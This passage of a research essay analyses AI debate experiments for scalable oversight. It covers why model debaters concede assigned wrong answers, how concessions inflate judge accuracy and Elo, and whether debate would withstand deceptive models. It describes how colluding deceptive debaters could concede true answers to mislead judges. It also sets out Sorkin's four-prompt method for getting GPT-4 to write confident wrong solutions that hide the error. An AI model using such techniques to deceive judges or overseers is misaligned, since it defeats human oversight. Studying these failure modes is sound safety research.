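|---|---|---|
| Honesty training | In RLHF models, on answers the model can tell are false | In a version of the model without that training |
| Lack of material | On short questions with one checkable solution | With a long text to quote, or a ready-made case for the wrong answer |
| Pressure | After a rebuttal, a critic's comments or a listener's doubts | When nobody objects |
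| Conflict with belief | On any answer the model rejects when asked directly, even a true one or an opinion | On answers the model already gives |

### Honesty training

Khan and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1 often conceded when assigned the wrong answer, even when the prompt explicitly told them not to. They attribute these concessions to the honesty that RLHF encourages. A model with this training may learn to correct any error it notices, but a debater on the wrong side has to leave the error in place and build on it. Khan and colleagues believe that "helpful-only" models, trained to carry out requests but not to refuse harmful ones, would debate better on exam questions, but they did not measure this.

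Khan and colleagues got their most useful evidence when they gave the debater on the wrong side tips on how to deceive, and judge accuracy rose. The debater was often admitting that it had the wrong answer. The story and the question hadn't changed, so a shortage of quotes can't explain the extra admissions. But the prompt both told the debater that its answer was wrong and described the task as deception. Khan and colleagues warn against doing either, but they don't separate the two effects or say how often the admissions occurred.

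Khan and colleagues' results for consultants also suggest that models argue for wrong answers less persuasively than they could. When a scoring model picked the most persuasive of several drafts, consultants improved more at defending wrong answers than right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that RLHF models start out good at defending right answers and poor at defending wrong ones, so extra drafts give them a chance to find deceptive approaches they wouldn't usually take. This evidence is only suggestive, because consultants with right answers may have had less room to improve. In debates, more persuasive debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones.

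RLHF doesn't leave models generally unable to lie. Across four experiments by Jones and colleagues, the prompt authorised language models to lie. The models made false statements in 94% of conversations when defending a false answer, compared with 7% when the answer was true.

One reason could be that RLHF raters can't penalise falsehoods they don't recognise, a weakness Michael and colleagues point out. If so, debaters should be most likely to correct errors that raters easily catch, such as a wrong sum, and least likely to correct a misleading selection of quotes from a story the raters haven't read. Concessions do seem to follow this pattern, but a lack of material to argue with would produce the same pattern.

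RLHF alone does not easily explain why debaters weaken their own side, because human advisers, who had no such training, failed to argue for their assigned answer more often than the models did. They seem to have failed partly because they knew less. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 used mathematics in 59% of its conversations, while people used it in 13% of theirs. Even when people were defending a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 4.8% for GPT-5. One person claimed that Mount Everest "isn't even a mile tall". Jones and colleagues can't tell whether these statements were mistakes or embellishments, but people who invent facts to support a true answer probably don't know enough real ones.

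People may also have made less effort. Their median message was 56 characters long, compared with 237 for GPT-5. Unwillingness to lie can't explain most of their conversations, since they made false statements in 88% of those where the assigned answer was false. In the other 12%, some people may have refused to lie or not bothered.

The human results show that RLHF isn't necessary for this behaviour, though it could still be a cause in models. Language models may also pick up the habit before RLHF, from human writing in which people who spot a mistake in a calculation usually correct it. If so, a helpful-only model would concede too.

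### Lack of material

Some wrong answers are almost impossible to defend in detail. In the sourdough question, for example, a debater assigned day 5 has to claim that the jar was half full then. But one more doubling would fill the jar on day 6 instead of day 10, so the debater refutes itself if it shows the reader this check. It can leave out the check, or it can get a step wrong on purpose, which works only if the reader misses the error.

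For any question with an agreed method of solution, a complete proof of a wrong answer must contain at least one bad step, because a valid argument from true premises can't reach a false conclusion. The debater defending that answer has to put the bad step in, and a model that can solve the problem can usually also see what is wrong with it.

When the story is long, the debater can argue for the wrong answer without saying anything false. It can choose a few accurate quotes that together suggest that answer and leave out the passage that settles the question.

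The best evidence for this explanation is that the same models behaved differently on different questions. Careful prompting made concessions rare on QuALITY, but Khan and colleagues couldn't eliminate them by prompting on datasets such as MMLU and AQuA. The models' training was the same in both cases, so training alone can't explain the difference. Jones and colleagues also found signs of a shortage. The odds that a language model used mathematics were 0.38 times as high when defending a false answer as when defending a true one. For appeals to general principles, such as scientific laws, the ratio was 0.64.

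Even on QuALITY, the wrong side has less material to support its answer. When Khan and colleagues allowed debaters to present only quotes, the judge was more accurate than when it saw both quotes and arguments. When they allowed only arguments, the judge was less accurate, because the debater on the wrong side could lie more easily. They also looked at the 16 drafts that GPT-4-Turbo wrote for each speech. Drafts for the wrong side varied more in persuasiveness, and their scores fell from round to round. That could mean the debater was running out of good quotes, although the scoring model was also given more of the opponent's case in later rounds.

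A lack of good arguments doesn't explain why a debater would concede, though, because it could still repeat a bad argument or attack its opponent. Khan and colleagues saw something like this on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions on which GPT-4 scored below 40%. They had the impression that the debaters didn't know enough to argue persuasively, so the debates didn't help the judge. On MMLU, debaters without a convincing case often conceded or pointed out their own errors instead. The contrast is anecdotal, but it suggests that a debater concedes when it has no good argument and also knows that its answer is wrong.

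### Pressure from critics, opponents and listeners

Models often become more agreeable when someone objects, as a debater's opponent always does. Concessions became more common when Khan and colleagues had debaters revise their speeches after a critic's comments. But they explain that the critic could ask for changes that a debater on the wrong side couldn't make. A request for a quote that doesn't exist, for example, exposes a lack of material as well as adding pressure, so either could have led to the concessions.

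Jones and colleagues' models conceded more often when a participant disagreed with them, but they also conceded at other times. Some softened their case without conceding, by acknowledging the participant's view with a phrase like "I get why you'd think that, but...". The odds of this were 1.68 times as high when the assigned answer was false. Models that acknowledged the participant's view had 0.39 times the odds of succeeding, but this association was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for the other strategies in the same conversation. A stubborn participant could also cause both the acknowledgement and the failure.

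Research on sycophancy helps only indirectly to explain why debaters weaken their own side. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) examined cooperative debates in which models dropped correct answers after reading their peers' reasoning. A prompt that encouraged models to put correctness ahead of agreement didn't appear to reduce these switches. Either deference is hard to remove by prompting, or the wrong arguments convinced the models.

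*The AI's Poker Face* (2026) studied spoken conversations in which some models had a stance to argue for and others didn't. It found sycophancy in about 87% of conversations where the model had a stance and 98% where it had none, so having a side to defend made little difference to how agreeable the models were. But a model can praise a listener's point and still hold its position, so the 87% figure doesn't measure how often models gave in.

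### Whether debaters expect to lose

A debater could also concede because its opponent has convinced it that it has lost. If so, its estimate of its chances of winning should fall before it concedes. Prasad and Nguyen (2025) measured these estimates, but not concessions, in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*. Ten models, including o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, argued six policy motions in 60 three-round debates. After each speech, the debater privately bet between 0 and 100 on its own victory and explained the bet.

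| Setting | Average bet after the opening | After the closing speech |
|---|---|---|
| Two different models | 72.9 | 83.3 |
| Two copies of one model, told that they were equally capable | 64.1 | 75.2 |
| Two copies, told that each had exactly a 50% chance | 50.0 | 57.1 |
| Two copies, with bets visible to both | 63.5 | 74.2 |

The two sides' chances of winning must add up to 100%, so an average bet above 50 is too high. In 61.7% of debates between different models, both sides closed with bets of at least 75. The losers must have been overconfident too, because they made half the closing bets and would have averaged about 67 even if every winner had bet 100.

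Average confidence also rose when Prasad and Nguyen told the models that their opponent was highly skilled, starting at 63.9 and increasing by 6.7 points. Asking the models to consider why the other side might win reduced the increase to about 3 points.

These results count against the idea that debaters usually concede because they think they're losing. They don't rule it out, because a policy motion has no correct answer, so neither side has to defend something it can tell is false. A model that does have to, such as one assigned day 5 in the sourdough question, might bet very differently. The bets are also self-reports, and in debates between different models, 9.4% of the numerical estimates in the private explanations didn't match the bet.

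Expecting to lose is a poor reason for a debater to concede, because conceding can only lower its chance of winning, even if that chance is just 10%. If it concedes anyway, something other than the aim of winning must be affecting what it writes.

### Conflict with the model's own belief

A model can defend a false answer without lying if it has made the same mistake itself, and it can argue insincerely for a true answer that it had rejected. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, point out that debate experiments with an answer key usually ignore this difference between being wrong and being insincere. They tested the difference on questions without a key, most of them moral dilemmas.

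The researchers asked o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each of 300 questions five times and treated a model's most frequent answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and discarded any on which a model changed its answer, which left 145. In the main debates, every pair of models argued each question twice, swapping sides, with three speeches per debater. Claude 3.5 Haiku was the judge.

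All four models had higher Elo ratings when they argued for their own beliefs than against them. In consultancy, they also won more often when they argued for their own beliefs. At first sight, this suggests that a model argues less well for a position it rejects.

But the judge's opinions could produce the same result. Suppose both debaters and the judge think obeying the law matters more than keeping a promise. The debater assigned to argue for keeping the promise loses because the judge already disagrees. When the debaters swap sides, the other one loses for the same reason. Both debaters then have a better record when arguing for what they believe, even if they argued equally well on both sides.

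Two results suggest that this happened. All four debaters put the law ahead of promises whenever the two conflicted. The judge picked the same side of a question in 84.5% of its repeated decisions on the main debates, whoever was arguing. Carro and colleagues conclude that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role.

Their other comparison goes against the idea that debaters hold back. GPT-5-chat read pairs of speeches by the same model on the same question, one for the model's belief and one against it, without being told which was which. For all four models, it rated the speeches against the model's belief as clearer and more relevant. Those speeches also tended to cite more evidence and attack the opponent more.

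Carro and colleagues suggest that lying may take more effort and lead to more elaborate arguments, as it can in people, but they doubt how far the comparison applies to AI. GPT-5-chat may also have had its own preferences. Still, a debater giving up on its side would probably write worse speeches, and these speeches looked better.

In another part of the study, the experimenters described a judge whose views opposed the model's and asked the model which position it would rather defend. The models frequently switched from their own position to the judge's, but they rarely switched when they had no description of the judge. Carro and colleagues call this sycophancy, though it is also a sensible choice for a model whose task is to persuade that judge.

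A moral dilemma has real arguments on both sides, so the debaters had good arguments available whatever they believed. The study suggests that conflict with belief isn't enough to make a debater undermine its own side when it has good arguments. It doesn't show what happens when a model defends an answer that contradicts facts it has learned. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of belief is fairly weak, since it only shows that a model gives the same answer consistently.

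### How the causes combine

The best-supported explanation is that a debater recognizes that its answer is wrong, can't find a respectable argument for it, and gives the right answer instead, as an assistant normally would. This would explain why concessions are rarer on QuALITY, where there is more to quote, and more common when a debater is told that its answer is wrong. Objections probably add to the effect by forcing the debater to look for support it doesn't have.

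RLHF is a plausible source of the habit, but none of these studies compares the same model with and without honesty training. There is less evidence that debaters concede because they expect to lose, or simply because they disagree with their side.

A debater may sometimes concede because it has lost track of which answer it was assigned. Claude 2.1 conceded less when Khan and colleagues added a message, written as if by the model, repeating which answer it had to defend, even though the message gave it no new arguments and didn't change its training.

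### An experiment to separate them

A direct test would have an RLHF model and a helpful-only version built from the same base model defend the same wrong answers to the same questions. Half the debaters would also receive a plausible written case for their assigned answer. Readers who didn't know which model wrote each speech would count concessions and failures to argue for the assigned answer.

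Let R₀ and H₀ be the rates of self-defeating responses for the RLHF and helpful-only models without the written case, and R₁ and H₁ the rates with it. If honesty training is the main cause, R should be higher than H in both conditions. If lack of material is the main cause, both models should improve by about the same amount when they receive the case. If the two causes combine as suggested above, honesty training should matter most when the debater has nothing to say:

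(R₀ − H₀) − (R₁ − H₁) > 0.

Small additions would be enough to test the other explanations. To test the effect of pressure from an opponent, half the debaters could face a real opponent and the rest a fixed speech with no argument in it. Khan and colleagues already use such a speech when scoring drafts: "My answer is the best choice, and my opponent is wrong." To test the effect of belief, experimenters could first ask each model the questions directly, then compare how it defends wrong answers it gave with how it defends wrong answers it rejected. A private bet after every speech would show whether a debater's confidence falls before it concedes.

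Each model would have to argue the wrong side in about 550 debates for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the concession rate from 8% to 4%, assuming the debates are independent. Concessions cluster on a few questions, so the real number would probably be higher.

A lower rate of concessions in the helpful-only model would be good evidence that the training it lacks contributes to them. Equal rates would be harder to interpret, because people who rate answers for helpfulness also prefer correct ones, so a helpful-only model may have learned much of the same honesty. Comparing versions of a model saved before and after all preference training would avoid this problem, but the earlier version might not follow the rules of a debate well enough to take part.

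## What concessions do to the evidence for debate

Concessions by the debater on the wrong side inflate judge accuracy. The size of this effect depends on how often debaters concede and how accurate the judge would have been without the concessions.

### How concessions raise accuracy

Suppose the debater on the wrong side concedes in a share c of debates, and the judge always believes it. In the other debates both sides argue to the end, and the judge is right with probability a. Measured accuracy is then

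c + (1 − c)a.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the debater concedes in 20% of debates, and that the judge is right in all of those and in 65% of the rest. The conceded debates contribute 20 percentage points to measured accuracy and the contested ones contribute 52 (65% of 80%). Measured accuracy is therefore 72%, although the judge is right in only 65% of debates where both debaters try to win.

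The extra 7 points equal c(1 − a), where c is the concession rate and a is the judge's accuracy without concessions, because a concession helps only on questions the judge would otherwise get wrong. Less accurate judges therefore gain the most. At the same concession rate, a judge who was guessing would go from 50% to 60% accuracy, while a judge who was right 90% of the time would only reach 92%.

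It's tempting to fix the problem by deleting the conceded debates. That recovers a, but a isn't necessarily the accuracy that the judge would have reached if nobody had conceded. Debaters seem to concede most on questions where the wrong answer is hardest to defend, and a judge would probably have got many of those right anyway. If the judge would have been right in 90% of the conceded debates, accuracy without concessions would be

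0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.65 = 0.70.

In that case concessions added only 2 points, and deleting them takes away 7. If the judge would have been guessing in those debates, the true figure is 62% and concessions added 10 points. Jones and colleagues had the same problem when they removed concessions from their persuasion data. The only way to find out which is true is to get the debater to argue those questions properly, which may not be possible.

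### Elo moves the other way

Now let the same debater face a copy of itself that never concedes but is otherwise identical. When the conceding debater has the right answer, it wins 65% of the time. When it has the wrong answer, it throws away 20% of the debates and wins 35% of the remaining 80%, which is 28%. Its average win rate is

(0.65 + 0.28)/2 = 0.465,

compared with 0.50 if it never conceded. To turn a win rate w into a difference in Elo ratings, rearrange the Elo formula:

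E₁ − E₂ = 400 log₁₀(w/(1 − w)).

For w = 0.465 this gives about −24. The table collects the results, all of which follow from the invented inputs.

| | Nobody concedes | Debater concedes on the wrong side 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accuracy, debater against an identical copy | 65% | 72% |
| Win rate against a copy that never concedes | 50% | 46.5% |
| Elo relative to that copy | 0 | −24 |
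| Apparent Elo advantage of having the right answer | 108 | 164 |

Khan and colleagues matched a GPT-4-Turbo debater that chose each speech from 4 drafts against one that chose from 16. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, the debater with fewer drafts won 46.6% of the time. Conceding a fifth of its wrong-side debates would therefore lower a debater's win rate about as much as cutting its drafts from 16 to 4.

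This is why Khan and colleagues recommend choosing prompts by Elo instead of judge accuracy. A prompt that makes a debater concede more often will raise judge accuracy but lower the debater's Elo rating, so tuning for accuracy may favor prompts that produce concessions.

Elo has its own blind spot, though. If two debaters concede at rates c₁ and c₂ on the wrong side, and are otherwise equal, the first one's win rate is

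1/2 + (c₂ − c₁)(1 − a)/2.

Only the difference between the two rates matters. If every debater in a tournament concedes 20% of the time, their relative ratings don't change, but the accuracy figures are still 7 points too high.

The win rate also changes only half as much as accuracy. In Khan and colleagues' tournament, each pair of debaters argued both sides of 291 questions, for a total of 582 debates. If those debates were independent, the standard error on a win rate would be about 2 percentage points, so a single match could easily fail to show a drop of 3.5 points. A good rating is therefore weak evidence that a debater doesn't concede, and it's safer to read the transcripts.

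The last row of the table matters for the claim that debate favours truth. Khan and colleagues measure the advantage of having the right answer as the difference between a model's ratings for defending right and wrong answers. Concessions add to this difference even if they are not evidence of how hard it is to defend a falsehood.

### A perfect score from a useless protocol

Khan and colleagues gave the debater arguing for the wrong answer its own prompt, with tips on deception. If the tips had worked, the judge would have been less accurate. Instead accuracy rose, by an amount they don't report, usually because the debater admitted that its answer was wrong. Someone who hadn't read the speeches could reasonably have concluded that the new prompt made debate work better.

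In the extreme case, the debater on the wrong side always concedes and the judge is always right. Khan and colleagues point out that this protocol would be useless if there were no answer key and the model didn't know the answer.

With separate prompts, the experimenter has to know which answer is wrong. When the debater confesses, it passes this information to the judge, so the judge learns the answer indirectly from the experimenter.

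Identical prompts remove this leak but leave another problem. Suppose a model would answer a share k of the questions correctly if asked directly, and always concedes when it disbelieves its assigned answer. If the model knows the answer, the debater on the wrong side concedes and the judge is right. If the model is mistaken, the debater on the right side concedes and the judge is wrong. After six speeches, the judge therefore reaches the same answer the model would have given directly, and judge accuracy is exactly k.

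Such a protocol could still appear to work very well. On QuALITY, a model judge that could read the story chose the right answer 92.5% of the time, while one that had to rely on a debate did so 75.6% of the time. If the debaters had known the answers as well as the judge with the story, and had always conceded when they disbelieved the answer they were defending, accuracy would have been about 17 points higher than with the debates.

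### The wrong side usually loses

An optimist might reason from the QuALITY results to AI safety in three steps:

1. Debaters with the wrong answer lose more often than debaters with the right one.
2. They lose because a false answer is harder to defend than a true one.
3. So debate favours the truth, even if a debater is a model that wants to deceive the judge.

There is good evidence on QuALITY that wrong-side debaters lose more. Khan and colleagues compared four conditions. GPT-4-Turbo served as both debater and consultant, using the best of 16 drafts.

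| Judge | Sees only the question and answers | Consultancy | Debate | Can read the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | Not tested; probably at least 89% |

The human figures for consultancy and debate come from 21 judges and 47 questions, and the 60% comes from a separate trial with 24 questions. Debate beat consultancy both when judges only read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and when they could ask questions along the way (p = 0.048). Each debate has one right side and one wrong side, so 88% accuracy means the wrong side lost 88% of the time.

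Debate has also helped people judge real-world claims, not only questions about fiction. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19 before and after reading AI arguments. Debate beat consultancy, with a gain of 15.2% for people with mainstream beliefs and 4.7% for sceptics.

But debate can make a judge less accurate even when the wrong side loses most debates. To tell whether debate helped, we need to compare the judge's accuracy with and without it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* accounts for what each judge believed before the debate. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.85% before the debate to 90.40% after it, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95%. The fall may be due to chance (p = 0.068), but on this sample Claude Sonnet 4 would have done better by ignoring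 the debates, even though the wrong side lost about 79% of them.

Before settling on QuALITY, Khan and colleagues also got disappointing results when they tested debate on ten public benchmarks, including MMLU. They used GPT-4 as both debaters and judge, so the judge knew as much as the debaters. Debate was less accurate than the best way of asking a single model on every benchmark except TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Concessions were common on datasets like MMLU and should have raised the score, so the judge must have been less accurate in the contested debates than the published figures suggest.

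### Hard to defend, or reluctant to try

A sceptic can argue that the debater defending the wrong answer loses partly because its training made it honest, and not only because falsehood is hard to defend, as optimists about debate claim. Concessions are a visible result of that honesty. But a model could also write a weak case for an answer it knows to be false without conceding anything, and tagging concessions would not detect this.

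These explanations have different implications for safety. If the facts themselves make a false answer hard to defend, deceptive debaters will find it hard too. But if the difficulty comes from honesty training, it could disappear in models that the training failed to make honest, which are the ones people most need to check.

Carro and colleagues argue that if a debater sincerely believes a false answer, it could defend that answer as effectively as its opponent defends the true one, which would undermine the premise of debate. This claim seems too strong for QuALITY. A sincere debater doesn't hold back, but its opponent can still quote the passage that proves the answer wrong.

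Concessions alone can't explain why debate beat consultancy in the table. To find out how many it would take, set the accuracy in contested debates equal to the accuracy of consultancy, and solve for c:

c = (debate − consultancy)/(1 − consultancy).

This is (0.756 − 0.54)/0.46, or 47%, for the model judge and 45% for human judges. The wrong side would have had to concede in nearly half of all debates, but Khan and colleagues describe self-defeating behaviour on QuALITY as rare.

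Consultants concede too, so concessions distort the comparison between debate and consultancy less than they distort the raw accuracy figures. Suppose a judge believes 90% of consultants arguing for the right answer and rejects 20% of those arguing for the wrong one, for an accuracy of 55%. If consultants with the wrong answer start to concede 20% of the time, the judge is right about 36% of them, and overall accuracy rises to 63%. In the earlier example, the same concession rate raised debate's accuracy from 65% to 72%, so debate's lead over consultancy only falls from 10 points to 9. Its lead over a judge with no help grows by 7 points, because that judge hears no debater who could concede.

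This doesn't rule out speeches that stick to their assigned side but argue for it weakly. The more useful evidence on that is what happened when the debaters became more persuasive.

### More persuasive debaters, more accurate judges

Khan and colleagues ran a tournament with 20 debaters, which were based on four language models and differed in how many drafts or critiques they could use. Debaters with higher overall ratings had a larger gap between their rating when arguing for right answers and their rating when arguing for wrong ones. Each debater then argued against a copy of itself on 400 new questions, and the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, was more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings. Accuracy also tended to rise with debater rating when Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo was the judge.

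If concessions had been the main reason for the judges' success, accuracy should have fallen as debaters improved. A debater that often concedes has a low rating but produces high accuracy, because its concessions make the judge's decision easy. A better debater should concede less. For example, suppose that improving a debater cuts its concession rate from 20% to 5% while measured accuracy rises from 72% to 76%. If the judge is always right after a concession, accuracy in the contested debates must have risen from 65% to about 75%, a larger gain than the overall figures show.

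That example assumes that better debaters concede less, but Khan and colleagues don't report each debater's concession rate. The strongest base model might also be the best at recognising that its answer is wrong, and so concede more. But the same upward trend appears among only the Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo debaters that differ in how many drafts they choose from. Having more drafts doesn't change what a model knows, and a scoring model that selects for persuasiveness is unlikely to pick a concession.

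Human judges showed a similar pattern, though with fewer debaters. In all the trials that used GPT-4 models, human judges of static debates were 86% to 92% accurate. They were less accurate in a trial with two weaker debaters, based on Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5. Those two debaters were 139 Elo points apart according to model judges but led to very similar results with human judges. The ratings evidently don't quite measure how persuasive a debater is to a human reader.

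In consultancy, by contrast, judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive and won more often, because choosing among more drafts helped consultants with wrong answers more than those with right ones. Debate used similar models and the same kind of optimisation, which suggests that having an opponent explains why judges became more accurate there.

Part of the contrast between debate and consultancy is arithmetic, however. Consultants have the wrong answer half the time, so judge accuracy must approach 50% as they get closer to convincing the judge every time, whatever they say. Khan and colleagues included the 50% point when they fitted their trend line. Debate has no such constraint, because one debater's win is the other's loss. The rise in debate accuracy is therefore more informative than the fall in consultancy accuracy.

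Human judges' mistakes help explain what the opponent contributes. The judges were wrong in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. Khan and colleagues read the failed consultancies and found that in 74% of them, the judge couldn't get the key evidence from a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. The consultants, which were models trained with RLHF, misled judges by quoting passages that seemed to support their case and leaving out the ones that refuted it.

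A debater can't hide a passage by leaving it out, because the opponent has read the same story and gains by quoting it. This gives the debater defending the true answer an advantage even over an opponent who is willing to lie. It's the best reason to think that the QuALITY results reflect more than trained honesty.

Longer debates did not make the model judges more accurate, which is evidence against the idea that lies become harder to sustain under questioning. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, accuracy stayed about the same as the number of rounds increased, and with GPT-3.5-Turbo it dropped markedly after the second round. Khan and colleagues infer that the wrong side becomes more persuasive to model judges as a debate goes on. They think the right side could prevent this by finding better quotes.

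### Debaters that want to deceive

The final step takes results from models that were prompted to lie and applies them to a model that deceives for its own reasons. Khan and colleagues don't take this step. They leave open whether debate would work with deceptive models, because RLHF had inclined their own models toward honesty.

A deceptive model would differ from these debaters in at least two ways. It wouldn't concede when it had something to gain from the wrong answer, so in the running example accuracy would fall from 72% to 65%. It might also argue the contested debates with more conviction. If that raised its win rate on the wrong side from 35% to 45%, accuracy would fall further, to 55%, which is close to guessing. The first loss is easy to estimate from transcripts, but the second isn't, because nobody knows how good a case the honest model could have written.

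The upward trend with persuasiveness doesn't settle the matter either. All 20 debaters came from RLHF models, so the trend compares better and worse persuaders with the same kind of training. Choosing the best of 16 drafts finds, at most, the most convincing of the lies a model tends to write.

Some later evidence is mildly reassuring. In persuasion experiments by Jones and colleagues, GPT-5 never conceded, yet in its final conversations it persuaded people 78% of the time when arguing for true answers and 63% of the time when arguing for false ones. Concessions can't have caused this difference, though it just missed significance (p = 0.060) and nobody argued for the other side.

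The advantage that comes from an opponent quoting the missing passage should survive deception better than the advantage that comes from reluctance. It needs several things to be in place:

- **The judge can check the evidence.** Without verified quotes, Khan and colleagues write, a debater could invent a different story in which its answer is correct, and a judge who hadn't read the original couldn't tell. They add that stronger models may know things that no tool can easily verify.
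- **The opponent is as able as the liar and wants to win.** A decisive passage is no help if the honest debater misses it or has a reason to keep quiet.
- **The judge can follow the argument.** On QuALITY the judge lacked only the story. A judge who also reasons less well than the debaters may not recognise a refutation when it comes.

The last condition could become harder to meet. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises the scaling results of Engels and colleagues, who compared four oversight games. They found that debate had the highest success rate at a fixed gap in Elo, but that success in all four games fell as the overseen system grew stronger. This is compatible with the upward trend on QuALITY, where both debaters improved together and the judge stayed good enough to follow them. Engels and colleagues instead varied the gap between the overseer and the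 system it oversees.

The QuALITY results therefore support only the narrower conclusion that it is hard for a debater to hide an important passage successfully when the judge can verify quotations from the text and two well-matched debaters both try to win. That would constrain a deceptive debater too, but it is still unknown how much of the measured accuracy would remain against one.

### When conceding is the right thing to do

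People who are using a model rather than testing it may want it to concede. If a nurse asks a model to justify a drug dose that is ten times too high, the most useful reply is that the dose is wrong. A model that had learned never to abandon an assigned position would instead give the nurse the best argument it could find for a dangerous dose.

The prompt for the interactive debaters and consultants on QuALITY included the statement that "winning the game is the primary objective, not absolute honesty". This is a reasonable instruction for a model in a debate experiment, but it would be a bad one for an assistant.

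Concessions can also be informative. Nearly all the language-model concessions that Jones and colleagues counted came from models defending a false answer, so a listener who sided against any model that conceded would almost always have been right. People using debate with models like these to answer real questions would have no reason to suppress concessions. They could end the debate at the first one.

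Researchers might let debaters choose which position to defend, as in the original debate proposal, instead of assigning sides. Carro and colleagues mention this version, which is called open debate. No debater then has to argue for something it disbelieves, so the problem of debaters lying reluctantly mostly disappears.

A model that reliably abandons false answers is a poor test of debate because it already does what debate is supposed to achieve. Debate also adds little for such a model, since a person could get the same answer by asking it directly, unless the model is mistaken and an opponent's objection would lead it to correct the mistake.

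In that last case the concession is a success for the protocol. A model might misread a story, defend the wrong answer in good faith, and give it up when its opponent quotes a passage it had overlooked. An experimenter who deleted this debate would fail to count a real benefit of the protocol. A concession in the opening speech is different, since the debate can't yet have changed the debater's mind.

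How to measure debate depends on what the experiment is for. An experimenter who wants to know whether debate would help with a particular honest but fallible model should leave the concessions in and compare the judge's accuracy with the model's own accuracy when asked directly. Testing whether a judge could withstand a determined liar requires debates in which the side defending the wrong answer argues as well as it can, and the experimenter should report how often that side failed to do so.

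Even in everyday use, a judge can't safely treat every concession as proof. If two copies of a deceptive model both want the judge to accept a false answer, the one with the right answer could give it up on purpose. Let d be the share of debates in which this happens, and assume that the two sides never concede in the same debate. Accuracy becomes

c + (1 − c − d)a.

If the wrong side never concedes, the right side concedes in 20% of debates, and the judge is still right in 65% of the rest, accuracy falls to 52%. A judge who had learned from honest models to trust concessions would be unable to avoid these errors, because conceding a true answer can look just like conceding a false one.

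## Asking for a plausible mistake before the argument

Telling a debater to hold its position doesn't give it an argument for that position, and an exam question has no long story to quote from. Khan and colleagues rewrote their prompts to stop debaters conceding on MMLU and on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, but the debaters still conceded.

*AI Debate Stability* (Sorkin, 2024) describes a sequence of prompts that seems to do better. In response, the model first identifies a mistake that could lead someone to the wrong answer, then writes up that mistake as a solution. Sorkin developed the prompts in a four-week project for BlueDot Impact's AI alignment course, and BlueDot counted the project among the top submissions.

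### From full debates to single solutions

Sorkin originally wanted to find out whether truth keeps its advantage when debaters are actively deceptive. The project began with full debates on MMLU's abstract algebra questions, with slightly modified versions of Khan and colleagues' prompts.

Neither judge was suitable. GPT-4 always chose the correct option, so a debate couldn't improve its accuracy, while GPT-3.5 generally could neither solve the problems nor judge the debates. Even on problems GPT-3.5 could solve by itself, it did worse when judging a debate. Its verdicts also depended on trivial changes in wording. When Sorkin replaced "think about" with "think thoroughly through" in the request, GPT-3.5 went from 7 correct out of 8 to 2.

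That is a tiny sample from an obsolete model. If all 16 judgements were independent, Fisher's exact test would give a p-value of about 0.04, but a researcher who tries several wordings is likely to report the one with the most striking effect. Still, Khan and colleagues had similar trouble with weak judges, often getting confusing results from GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude, especially on small samples. They also found that Claude 2 did no better on MMLU after reading arguments by GPT-4 than it did alone, and suspected that Claude 2 couldn't weigh the arguments well enough.

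When GPT-4 was assigned a wrong answer in Sorkin's debates, it undermined that answer by default, even when the prompt told it not to deviate from it. A better judge wouldn't have fixed this, so Sorkin narrowed the project to getting GPT-4 to write a single wrong solution without revealing that it was wrong.

### The four prompts

The prompts come one after another in the same conversation, so the model can use its earlier replies. Suppose the question is the additive order of 6 modulo 15, which is 5, and the assigned answer is 3. The replies described here are made up for illustration.

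1. The first prompt asks the model to answer the question as well as it can. It calculates 15/gcd(6, 15) = 15/3 and answers 5.
2. The second gives the model the assigned answer, calls it incorrect, and asks what mistakes could have led to it. The model might suggest that someone took gcd(6, 15) = 3 as the order, or misread 6 as 5, whose order really is 3. Someone might also have listed the running totals 6, 12, 3 and stopped there.
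3. The third asks the model to select one mistake and describe in detail what must have happened. It picks the first: the student remembered that the greatest common divisor matters, but forgot to divide 15 by it.
4. The fourth asks for a complete incorrect solution that follows this reasoning, written as a confident student would write it. The model writes: "Since 6 = 2 × 3 and 15 = 3 × 5, their greatest common divisor is 3. The order of 6 modulo 15 is this common divisor, so the order is 3."

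The arithmetic in the final solution is correct, and the only false step is the rule in its second sentence. In a debate, the judge could be shown only this last reply, because the earlier replies include the right answer and a statement that the assigned answer is incorrect.

### Why this might stop a model conceding

Khan and colleagues warn that a debater is more likely to concede if its prompt admits that its answer is wrong or recommends deception. Sorkin's second prompt calls the answer incorrect, yet concessions apparently almost disappeared. This may be because Sorkin's prompts mention neither a judge nor deception, whereas a debater is asked to persuade a judge. A teacher might ordinarily ask for an explanation of a student's error, and a model that provides one isn't misleading the person who asked. The solution becomes deceptive only when an experimenter shows it to a judge without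 the rest of the conversation.

The prompts also give the model an argument before it writes its speech. A debater that works out the order of 6 during its speech may get 5 halfway through, and then has to concede or contradict itself. After Sorkin's first three prompts, the model already has the answer it must reach, 3, and the false step that leads there.

Casting the debater as a confident student may also help, because a student can miss a mistake that an expert would be expected to correct. *Arguing for the Truth*, a later project from the same course, told Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to debate MMLU questions as experts in the relevant subject. In several debates on algebra, mathematics and physics, both models abandoned their assigned answers, and some debaters on the wrong side proposed working out the right answer together. Claude acknowledged its instruction to hold its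 position, but added that "as a mathematician, I must acknowledge when a mathematical argument is definitively incorrect". The project didn't run the same debates with a different role, so it can't show that the expert role caused this.

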